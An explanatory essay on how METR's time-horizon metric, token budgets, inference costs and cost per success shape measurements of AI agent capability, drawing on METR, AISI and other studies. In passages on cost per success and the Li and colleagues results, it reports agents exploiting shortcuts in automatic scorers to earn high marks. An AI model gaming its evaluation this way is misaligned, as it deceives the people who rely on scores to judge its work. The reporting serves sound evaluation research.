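# Inference Cost and Elapsed Time in Measuring AI Capability

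## What a human-time difficulty scale measures and what it leaves out

The time horizon measures an AI system's capability as the length of task, in skilled human time, at which the system has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. A system with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its plot of time horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known charts of AI progress.

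Human time serves here as a scale of difficulty. It does not record how much text the AI system generated, what that text cost, or how long the AI took to do the work. A time horizon therefore does not provide the prices a company needs to choose between hiring a person and running an AI system, or the AI's working speed, which anyone estimating how far AI can speed up research needs to know.

### How METR builds the number

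The systems discussed here are language models, which read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token. A model on its own only produces text, so engineers put it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools such as a command line, feeds the result of each action back to it, and sets its prompts and limits. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which can take many steps on one task. The inference cost of running an agent is usually the number of tokens multiplied by their price. Some tasks also require compute for experiments. For example, an agent trying to make a neural network train faster has to run training experiments, and this experiment compute adds to the cost of running the agent.

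In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics processor. The team hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, timed them, and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. For example, if three people fix a bug in two, four and eight hours and a fourth gives up, the task's length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is four hours, and the failed attempt is not counted. For 21 tasks, the team had no human timings and used its own estimates.

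Next the agent attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. METR now makes six, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its estimates. An automatic scorer marks each run as a pass or a fail. If a task has a sliding score, a run passes if it reaches a threshold that the evaluators choose to represent human performance.

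The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and fails:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The fit gives β, which sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is 50%.

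An imaginary agent makes six attempts at each of four tasks. It passes five times on a 24-minute task, four times on a one-hour task, twice on a four-hour task and once on a ten-hour task. With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t). When h is two hours, the curve fits all four results exactly. For the four-hour task, for example, 2 / (2 + 4) is one third, or two passes in six. The agent's 50% time horizon is therefore two hours, although no task in the set took anyone two hours. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

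A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of about that length, and an agent's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR gives GPT-5 as an example, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Paying for more attempts of the same kind would therefore help little on the tasks that the agent failed every time.

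### The trend and the current values

In the original study, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). In January 2026, METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of the more recent models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new set, compared with 165 on the old one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

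The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. In the January set, METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee, describes an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November tasks extend the range, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times for these tasks are also mostly estimates.

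In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic timing error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor carries over to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains unresolved and could change the doubling time as well.

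### What "two hours" means

A two-hour time horizon refers to two hours of a person's work, though many readers take it to be the length of time an agent can work by itself. Running an agent for 27 hours therefore does not show that it has a 27-hour horizon. The agent may need much less time than a person, and METR says that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. This is largely because they take fewer actions, often writing a program in one go where a person would revise it and looking fewer things up. METR does not publish exact running times, because these vary greatly with the company that serves the model and the details of the agent's setup.

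A large volume of work is also not necessarily a long task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people (or copies of a model) could each solve one. It wants long tasks that nobody can easily split, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. Running more copies of an agent in parallel isn't enough to get through such a task, so the speed of a single agent still matters.

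A task's human time also depends on who is timed. METR times professionals who have no prior context on the task, much like a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues tried a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. This choice affects any later conversion of a time horizon into money, because at equal wages a maintainer would do the same job for a fraction of what a contractor would cost.

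Equal distances on the scale also don't represent equal increases in difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. So going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

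### The budget behind the number

The agent also spends resources on a task, and METR (2026), in a July review of capability metrics, shows how the measurement treats that spending. A task can be described by two curves, one giving the score a person reaches at each level of spending and the other giving the agent's. The evaluator picks a target score and uses the human curve to find how much time a person needs to reach it. That time becomes the length of the task. The evaluator then runs the agent at one fixed level of spending and checks whether it reaches the target. The final number therefore reflects human spending but doesn't record the agent's, which is a setting of the test.

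METR makes that setting generous. Kwa and colleagues gave models token limits high enough for success rates to level off. METR still caps the tokens and time of each run, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. The limits are generous because the test is meant to measure what an agent can do, and a tight limit would make it hard to tell whether an agent failed because it lacked the ability or because it hit the limit. Where performance really has levelled off, doubling the limit doesn't change the horizon, so nobody needs to know the exact limit.

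METR's review notes that a score taken at the plateau is not well defined if performance keeps rising. In another July paper, which proposes a measure based on budgets, METR (2026) acknowledges that the time horizon method does not fully specify how many tokens, how much experiment compute or how much calendar time agents and people may use. METR considers this gap less important if agents stop improving at a cost well below a person's, but important if an agent is still improving when its token bill approaches the human wage bill, or if another resource, such as computing time for experiments, is the real bottleneck.

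At $150 an hour, the rate METR uses for skilled labour in that paper, paying a person to do an eight-hour task costs $1,200. Suppose one agent succeeds on 50% of such tasks with a budget of $10 per attempt, and does no better with $100 or $1,000. Its horizon is eight hours at all three budgets, so leaving out the budget loses little information. Suppose another agent succeeds 35% of the time with $100, 50% with $1,000 and 60% with $10,000. Its horizon is shorter than eight hours at the first budget, eight hours at the second and longer at the third, where a single attempt may cost more than eight times the person's fee.

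The token limit can determine whether it is possible to calculate a time horizon. METR's review cites a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, capped its agents at 2.5 million tokens because they succeeded too often without the cap to calculate one. A horizon from that test measures the agent's performance under that cap. How often real agents resemble the second imaginary agent is an empirical question, and researchers disagree about whether AI work is becoming more expensive relative to human labour as tasks lengthen.

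Even when two agents have both levelled off, equal horizons can conceal very different machines. Let agents A and B each have an eight-hour time horizon, and let each make one attempt at an eight-hour task:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Skilled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 million | 40 million | – |
| Price per million tokens | $3 | $10 | – |
| Experiment compute | none | $200 | none |
| Total cost | $6 | $600 | $1,200 |
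| Elapsed time | 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 8 hours |

A and B would sit at the same height on METR's chart, yet B uses 20 times as many tokens, costs 100 times as much and takes 10 times as long. Each attempt by B costs half of what the person charges, and about half of B's attempts fail, so it is doubtful whether B saves any money, while A clearly does. If the work consists of steps that must be done in order, A can make twelve attempts in the person's working day, while B can make one and have a little over an hour left. The token count alone cannot be used to work out the cost, because B's tokens are more expensive and it also rents processors for its experiments. Neither the token count nor the cost can be used to work out the elapsed time.

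## What one agent run costs, and the cost of a correct result

The simplest way to estimate the cost of a run is to multiply the number of tokens by a price. A real bill includes several prices and may leave out the computers the agent rents and the time people spend on the job. A buyer also pays for failed attempts, so a correct result can cost much more than a single run.

### The parts of the bill

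Companies charge more per token for output, the tokens a model writes, than for input, the tokens it reads. Many also discount cached input, which is text the model has read recently. According to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

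The discount matters because a model keeps no memory from one call to the next. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scaffold usually sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step, including the task description, everything the model has written and every tool result. Whoever runs the agent therefore pays for the same text repeatedly.

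Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to GPT-6.2 Astra. The first call contains 22,000 tokens of instructions and files. In each call the model writes 1,000 tokens and a tool returns another 1,000, so the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens a step. With every repeated token in the cache, the bill is:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 220,000 | $8.00 | $1.76 |
| Cached input | 11,880,000 | $0.40 | $4.75 |
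| Output | 100,000 | $40.00 | $4.00 |
| Total | 12,200,000 | | $10.51 |

The model reads 121 tokens for every one it writes. Without the discount, the run would cost about $101. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, charged $10, $1 and $50 for the three kinds of token, so the same run would have cost $19.08. OpenAI therefore cut the two headline prices by 20%, while the total cost of this run fell by 45%.

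Some tools add their own costs to a run. *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents business questions about collections of reviews, images and documents, along with a query tool that runs language models over the data. Calls to this tool accounted for 61% of all spending. With the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, the tool cost $17.36 per run in one scaffold and $4.23 in another. Counting only the agent's own tokens would have left out most of the spending and the main difference between the two scaffolds.

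Experiment compute is easy to overlook for the same reason. Wiedmann and colleagues gave coding agents a graphics processor and asked them to operate published scientific models, such as one that predicts how RNA folds. They limited each run's time but not its tokens, because runs spend most of their time executing code, which a token limit doesn't restrict. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, holding a processor for 12 hours adds $36, more than three times the token bill above.

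A run also takes human time, because somebody has to write the task description and somebody usually has to check the result. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, four minutes of checking costs $10, about as much as the whole imaginary run. Writing a more detailed description may be worth the time. Wiedmann and colleagues varied how much they told the agent, from the bare task to a full recipe for using the right scientific model. This information affected the results more than the time limit or the size of the language model did, and it also reduced cost. They tested only four tasks, with agents running on mid-sized open models, and a stronger model might need less explanation.

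### What a list price and a token count leave out

A list price is what a company chooses to charge. It may include profit and a contribution to the cost of training the model, or it may be below the cost of running the model because the company wants customers. When OpenAI cut its price for cached input by 60%, outsiders could not tell whether caching had become cheaper to provide or the company had accepted a lower margin. Customers don't need to know which it was, but anyone estimating how many agents an AI company could run on its own hardware does, because the company pays for chips and electricity, not its own list price.

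Token counts avoid the pricing problem, but they are hard to compare across models. Companies split text into tokens differently, so the same document can have different token counts for two models. Some models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. A token from a large model also takes more computing than one from a small model.

*Efficient Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) ran several models in one scaffold on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and several steps of reasoning. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.1 were nearly equal in accuracy, at 52% and 53%. GPT-4.1 used 3.5 times as many tokens per question (243,000 against 69,000), but o1 cost 2.7 times as much ($1.91 against $0.71) because its tokens were so much more expensive. Both models are old now, but any model with expensive tokens can use fewer of them than a model with cheap tokens and still cost more.

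### Cost per success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine cost and reliability in one number:

v = C / R

C is the average cost of one attempt, R is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and v is the expected cost of one correct result, or the cost per success. Let N be the expected number of attempts until the first success. The buyer always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − R it fails and the buyer has to start again, so N = 1 + (1 − R)N. Solving this gives N = 1/R. Each attempt costs C on average, so v = C/R. If the agent never succeeds, the cost per success is infinite.

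In a new hypothetical example, agent A costs $6 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, so its cost per success is $15. Agent B costs $16 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so its cost per success is $20. Agent A is the better buy as long as the buyer can tell a failure from a success at no cost.

If a person must check each attempt at a cost of $10, the formula becomes (C + H) / R, where H is the cost of a check. Agent A then costs $16 / 0.4, or $40 per success, and agent B costs $26 / 0.8, or $32.50. Agent B is now cheaper because it needs only 1.25 checks on average for each good result, while agent A needs 2.5. The two agents tie when a check costs $4, which buys 96 seconds of a reviewer's time at $150 an hour. Few people could review a substantial piece of software that quickly, so the more reliable agent will often be cheaper even if its tokens cost much more. The buyer pays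 for writing the task description only once, however many attempts follow, so that cost raises both totals equally and doesn't change which agent is cheaper.

A check can also pass a bad result. Suppose it does so on 6% of each agent's attempts. A buyer who retries until something passes will then accept bad work 13% of the time from agent A (6 in 46) and 7% from agent B (6 in 86). This happens with real agents. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 252 solutions, the best that seven models produced on long research and engineering tasks, and found that 16 exploited a shortcut in the automatic evaluation.

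The other assumption is that retries are independent, so a failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt. Real agents often violate this assumption, as METR's GPT-5 agent did on the tasks it failed every time. An average success rate hides this. Suppose an agent costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% of the time on another. Its average success rate is 50%, which suggests a cost of $20 per success. But the first task costs $11.11 to complete and the second costs $100, an average of $55.56. The $20 figure is right for a buyer who tries each task once and keeps whatever works, while a buyer who needs both tasks done should expect to pay an average of $55.56 per task. Erol and colleagues avoid the problem by defining v separately for each task. They also include a human expert as an option on every task, so the lowest available cost is finite even where all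 the models fail.

Both C and R are hard to measure well. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each setup of their agent five times, and in 42% of cases some of the runs finished and others did not. They conclude that comparing setups takes about five runs of each. Even five runs can give a large error. An agent that costs $10 a run and has a true success rate of 50% will often succeed in two or three runs out of five, which would put its cost per success at $25 or $16.67 instead of the true $20. Costs can vary even more than success rates. In one of Kłeczek and colleagues' tests, three runs of the same agent on the same task cost $23.94 on average, with a standard deviation of $32.54.

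### Comparing agents on score and cost

Cost per success doesn't show how many tasks an agent fails to complete. In the OPPO team's results, Qwen3-30B-A3B was the cheapest model by this measure, at $0.13 per success, but it answered only 18% of the questions correctly and none of the hardest ones. A plot of score against cost shows both.

On such a plot, one agent beats another outright if it is better on one axis and no worse on the other. The agents that no other agent beats form the Pareto frontier. Agents A and B are both on it when checking is free, since A is cheaper and B is more reliable. Suppose a third agent costs $12 and succeeds 55% of the time. Neither A nor B beats it outright, but a buyer who sends half of the jobs to each pays an average of $11 per job and gets 60% of them done, which is better on both counts. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024)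 therefore joins neighbouring agents on the frontier with straight lines and excludes any agent that falls below a line.

That paper did much to make the case for reporting cost. At the time, researchers were publishing increasingly elaborate coding agents and reporting only their accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues reran three of them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with very simple alternatives. One called the model up to five times until its code passed the example tests, adding a little randomness each time. Another began with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure. The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than the simple retry method. Two of the three elaborate agents cost over 50% more than retrying, and the third cost over 50 times more.

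Retrying works well on HumanEval because the benchmark supplies tests that detect many failures for free. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that planning and self-correction may help more on harder programming tasks. Their more lasting point is that if retrying alone can raise accuracy, an agent with a higher score may have a better design or may just have spent more, and nobody can tell which without knowing the cost.

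### How leaderboards report cost now

Several leaderboards now report cost alongside scores. Artificial Analysis publishes a cost per task for its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $4 per task on that index. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scores about the same as the previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 15% of the cost per task. Most of that saving comes from Sol's list prices, which are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's. The rest presumably comes from using fewer tokens or more cached ones.

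ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of reasoning tests, has reported cost for longer. Its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winning entry's result in that year's competition as 24% at $0.20 per task. The current test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost of the model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. It does so for two scaffolds:

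| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

In both columns, runs with more effort cost less. A model that reasons more about each move finishes a game in fewer moves, and therefore fewer calls. The difference between the columns comes from memory. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it selects, while the provider adapter preserves its earlier reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported this effect with an earlier model.

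*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the near-perfect result to the scaffold, or harness. That seems too strong, since the adapter manages the model's memory but the model still has to work out the games. Quoting a cost for GPT-6 Astra on this test without naming the scaffold would be just as misleading, because at medium effort the adapter cut the bill by 60% while the score rose two and a half times. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with an adapter. Once several systems are at the top of the scale, cost is one of the few remaining ways to compare them.

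Li and colleagues tested seven models on 36 tasks closer to real research, such as improving a machine-learning model or speeding up code for graphics processors, with time limits of two to 12 hours. All the models used the same scaffold and attempted each task three times. An automatic scorer rated each result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting solution and an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest best-of-three score, 0.790, at a mean cost of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at a mean cost of $16.50.

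Those dollar figures are averages over the three attempts, so a buyer who wants the best of three has to pay about three times as much:

| | Cost of one attempt | Average score | Cost of three attempts | Best score of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $89.90 | 0.739 | about $270 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.5 | $16.50 | 0.663 | about $50 | 0.772 |

Three attempts by GPT-5.5 therefore cost a little over half as much as one attempt by Opus 4.7, and the best of them scores higher than the average Opus attempt. This advantage depends on a scorer that picks out the best attempt for free and can't be gamed. Eight of GPT-5.5's 36 best results exploited shortcuts, accounting for half of the 16 solutions that did so. A buyer who inspected the work would therefore have to reject some results that scored well.

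The absolute costs are also uncertain. Li and colleagues priced every input token at the full rate, without caching discounts. The same choice would make the imaginary run at the start of this section nearly ten times as expensive, so real customers may pay far less than $89.90 or $16.50. Caching discounts could also change the gap between the models if one rereads more text than the other. On the other hand, the figures cover only model use, not the hardware on which the agents ran their experiments. Dividing cost by score would not give a cost per success, because a score of 0.7 on a sliding scale is not a 70% chance of success. A buyer would first have to decide what score is good enough and then count how often each model reaches it.

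### Alternatives to dollars

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the right unit of cost depends on the purpose. A researcher who compares models over several years has reason to avoid dollars, because prices change and large companies can run models more cheaply than small companies can. For someone choosing a product, dollars are the right measure, and substitutes can mislead. In their example, a chart by Mistral, a French AI company, uses the number of active parameters (those that run for each token) to represent cost. The chart shows Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 13B costing about the same, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

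Output tokens per task are a more common substitute. Artificial Analysis plots one Pareto frontier for cost per task and another for output tokens per task, and OpenAI's models make up most of both. Models from Anthropic and Meta are also on the cost frontier, but the only model on the token frontier that isn't from OpenAI is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Meta's place on the cost frontier must therefore be partly due to low token prices, which a token count can't show. Output token counts also leave out input, which made up 62% of the bill in the imaginary run above.

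Kłeczek and colleagues propose a measure called capability-adjusted token cost, which tries to remove the effect of pricing while still charging more for the use of a stronger model. For each call to a model, it is:

k × (new input + 0.1 × cached input + 1.25 × cache writes + 5 × output)

Cache writes are tokens that the provider stores for later calls. The measure adds up the result over all calls, including those made through tools. The factor k stands for the model's capability and comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. k equals the odds that people prefer the model to a fixed reference model, Llama 3.3 70B. If people prefer a model twice as often as they prefer the reference, k is 2.

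Claude Opus 4.8 has a k of 2.45 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 has 2.29. If both used the same tokens as the imaginary run, with the new input stored in the cache, the adjusted cost would be about 4.8 million for Opus and 4.5 million for Sonnet, a difference of 7%. In dollars, Sonnet would be 60% cheaper.

The best choice of agent can depend on whether a buyer compares dollar cost or adjusted cost. Kłeczek and colleagues compared five agents on three tasks and on the average of the three, for 20 cases in total. In eight cases the agent was on both Pareto frontiers, in nine it was on neither, and in three it was on only one. On a marketing task, for example, an agent with Sonnet 5 was on the dollar frontier, but an agent with GPT-5.6 Sol did better work for only $1.06 more, and its adjusted cost was 46% lower. A small price change could reverse the buyer's choice. Some of the three disagreements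 may be due to chance, however, because each agent had only three runs and costs varied widely.

The adjusted measure still depends partly on prices, because its weights for the different kinds of token copy the ratios in Anthropic's price list. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input price for cached tokens, where the formula assumes a tenth, so by OpenAI's ratios the formula gives cached text twice its proper weight. Kłeczek and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't correct for differences in how models split text into tokens or how long they reason, and they treat popularity on Arena as only a rough proxy for capability. The measure also gives an odd result when used to measure progress, since a better model that uses the same tokens and costs no more to run than its predecessor has a higher adjusted cost.

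Each of these substitutes discards information. If evaluators publish the number of new input, cached input and output tokens alongside the dollar total and the date, readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. The imaginary run's 12.2 million tokens cost $19.08 on one OpenAI price list and $10.51 on the next, and a reader couldn't calculate either total from the other alone.

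## How scores rise with the token budget

An agent's score often depends on its token budget, the largest number of tokens it may use on one attempt. A budget curve plots the score against that budget. A single score describes the agent well if the curve is flat, but if the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score partly reflects how many tokens the evaluator was willing to pay for.

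### What the extra tokens buy

With more tokens, a model can reason for longer before each action, and an agent can take more steps, such as running its code, reading the error message and fixing the bug. A long run eventually exceeds the amount of text a model can read at once. Many scaffolds then use compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. The evaluator can also run the agent from scratch several times and keep the best result.

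Keeping the best result requires a reliable way to recognise it. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being right, ten attempts contain at least one right answer 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A reliable test would find that answer, but an attempt picked at random would still be right only 10% of the time. METR's review of capability metrics cites a study of repeated sampling in which the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew across four orders of magnitude. Majority votes and learned scoring models, which don't need a way to verify answers, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

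Longer reasoning and self-correction can work without an outside check, but a check often helps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let models submit up to 999 answers in one run. Some runs told the model whether each answer was right, and others only acknowledged receipt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems where the agent can run code to test its ideas, resubmission added 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without, and the difference was not significant.

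The scoring helped even the runs without feedback, because it gave credit if any of the submitted answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. Users without an answer key should therefore expect lower solve rates than those reported.

### How to build a budget curve

Evaluators can measure the whole curve with one set of runs by giving the agent a generous limit, recording when each run first succeeds, and calculating what the score would have been with an earlier cut-off. Suppose an agent makes five runs with a limit of 50 million tokens, succeeding after 1 million, 4 million and 20 million tokens and failing twice. Its score is 20% at 2.5 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses the same method for security tasks, measuring the budget in dollars and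 not telling the agents that they have one.

This method assumes that an agent with a small budget would act as it does in the first part of a long run. A person with a day to finish a job plans differently from someone with a week, and METR argues that agents should ideally know their budget too. The alternative is to make separate runs at each budget and tell the agent its limit. The setup in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), for example, lets agents check their remaining tokens and time at any point. With separate runs, a curve with six points requires six sets of runs. METR says it is unclear how much the two methods differ in practice.

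Papers also count tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues count every token in full, including text that the model rereads at each step. *Agent in a Bottle* gives cached input a tenth of the weight of new input, and output twice the weight of new input. If new input counts as one, the hypothetical 12.2-million-token run in the previous section would use only 1.6 million tokens of a budget weighted this way.

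Some features of a curve come from the rules of the test. In METR's charts of time horizon against tokens, a run counts as a failure at every cut-off before it finishes, even if the agent already had a working solution. The scaffold reminds a model to submit when the model nears its token limit, and some curves jump at that point. With a smaller limit, the reminder would have come earlier, and perhaps the jump too.

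Agents that stop early cause the opposite problem, since a curve can flatten merely because the agent quit. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours on a graphics processor to train a language model. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a blog post by METR staff, joelbkr points out that several models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. Telling agents their time limit may not solve this, since they judge their own pace poorly. In a preliminary test in *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted about an hour and a half for most tasks, regardless of how long they took.

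Evaluators can prompt an agent to keep working. McFadyen and colleagues asked models to refine their answer or try something different, and ended a run after three essentially identical submissions in a row. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended this way, so runs hardly ever reached the token limit.

A curve of the best result so far can also rise through luck. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tests many changes will eventually get a fast time by chance, and a best-so-far curve never comes back down. The curves for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed progress, but when METR timed each agent's final training code again, neither was faster than the starting point.

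### The AI Security Institute's study

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, is the largest comparison of token budgets. Much of the technical detail is in McFadyen and colleagues' paper. The study tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. All the models used the same simple scaffold with compaction and made five runs per task, both with and without feedback. The table gives the average gain from raising the token limit above the top of the range that published tests usually allow. The last column expresses each gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

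| Benchmark | Type of work | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
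| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks would rise little beyond the usual token limits. That is reasonable for SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, however, they raised the limit by only 37%, and scores rose by 1.3 points, a rate of about nine points per tenfold increase in tokens. This estimate is rough because the gain varied by about a point between models, but all six models were still improving at the limit. Over a wider range, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, AISI reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%.

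The study also reuses AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests. The first is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and recover a hidden piece of text. The limit was 50 million tokens, and agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million. The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

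AISI calculated time horizons for the capture-the-flag tasks at different token cut-offs, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. For the best current models, the horizon was about two hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. For one less capable recent model, it rose from 40 minutes to four hours.

For models released over the past year, the horizon's growth trend was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had previously estimated, with the 2.5 million limit, that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months, though the two estimates cover different periods.

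A low token limit can make the trend look slower because long tasks need more tokens. AISI identified the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, and found that this minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a human. A limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. That makes little difference to an old model that would have failed them anyway, but it hides much of what a new model can do. Suppose an older model's horizon is one hour at a small limit and two hours at a large one, while a newer model's is two hours at the small limit and 14 hours at the large one. Progress between the models is then one doubling at the small limit and nearly three at the large one.

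McFadyen and colleagues examined where the newer models' gains came from on six of the benchmarks. On all six, newer models solved more tasks. On five, they were more reliable on the tasks they could solve, and on four they used fewer tokens per solution. However, AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

The direction of these results is better established than the 14-hour figure. An earlier AISI report on the same kind of cyber tasks included only six tasks of eight hours or more. The agents also learned whether they had captured the flag. A real attacker would often get this feedback too, but many other kinds of work don't provide it.

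### METR's flatter curves

METR's own tests show much smaller gains. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget at the time, and METR reports that the benefit beyond 5 million was modest. Its chart suggests that the other models it compared would not have gained much from larger budgets either. (Toby Ord, a philosopher, has used one of METR's charts to study a different question, what long tasks cost.)

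In a second test, METR (2026) compared its usual scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near the limit of 8 million tokens. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

Older models may account for part of the disagreement. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, found that models released in November 2025 were much better than earlier ones at using very large budgets. GPT-5 and many of the other models METR tested are older than that. But METR also tested Opus 4.5, which isn't, so age can't be the whole explanation. The kind of task probably matters too, since an agent trying to break into a system can test one idea after another and can detect when it has succeeded. AISI cites METR's results as a reason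 not to assume that its own cyber findings apply to all software work.

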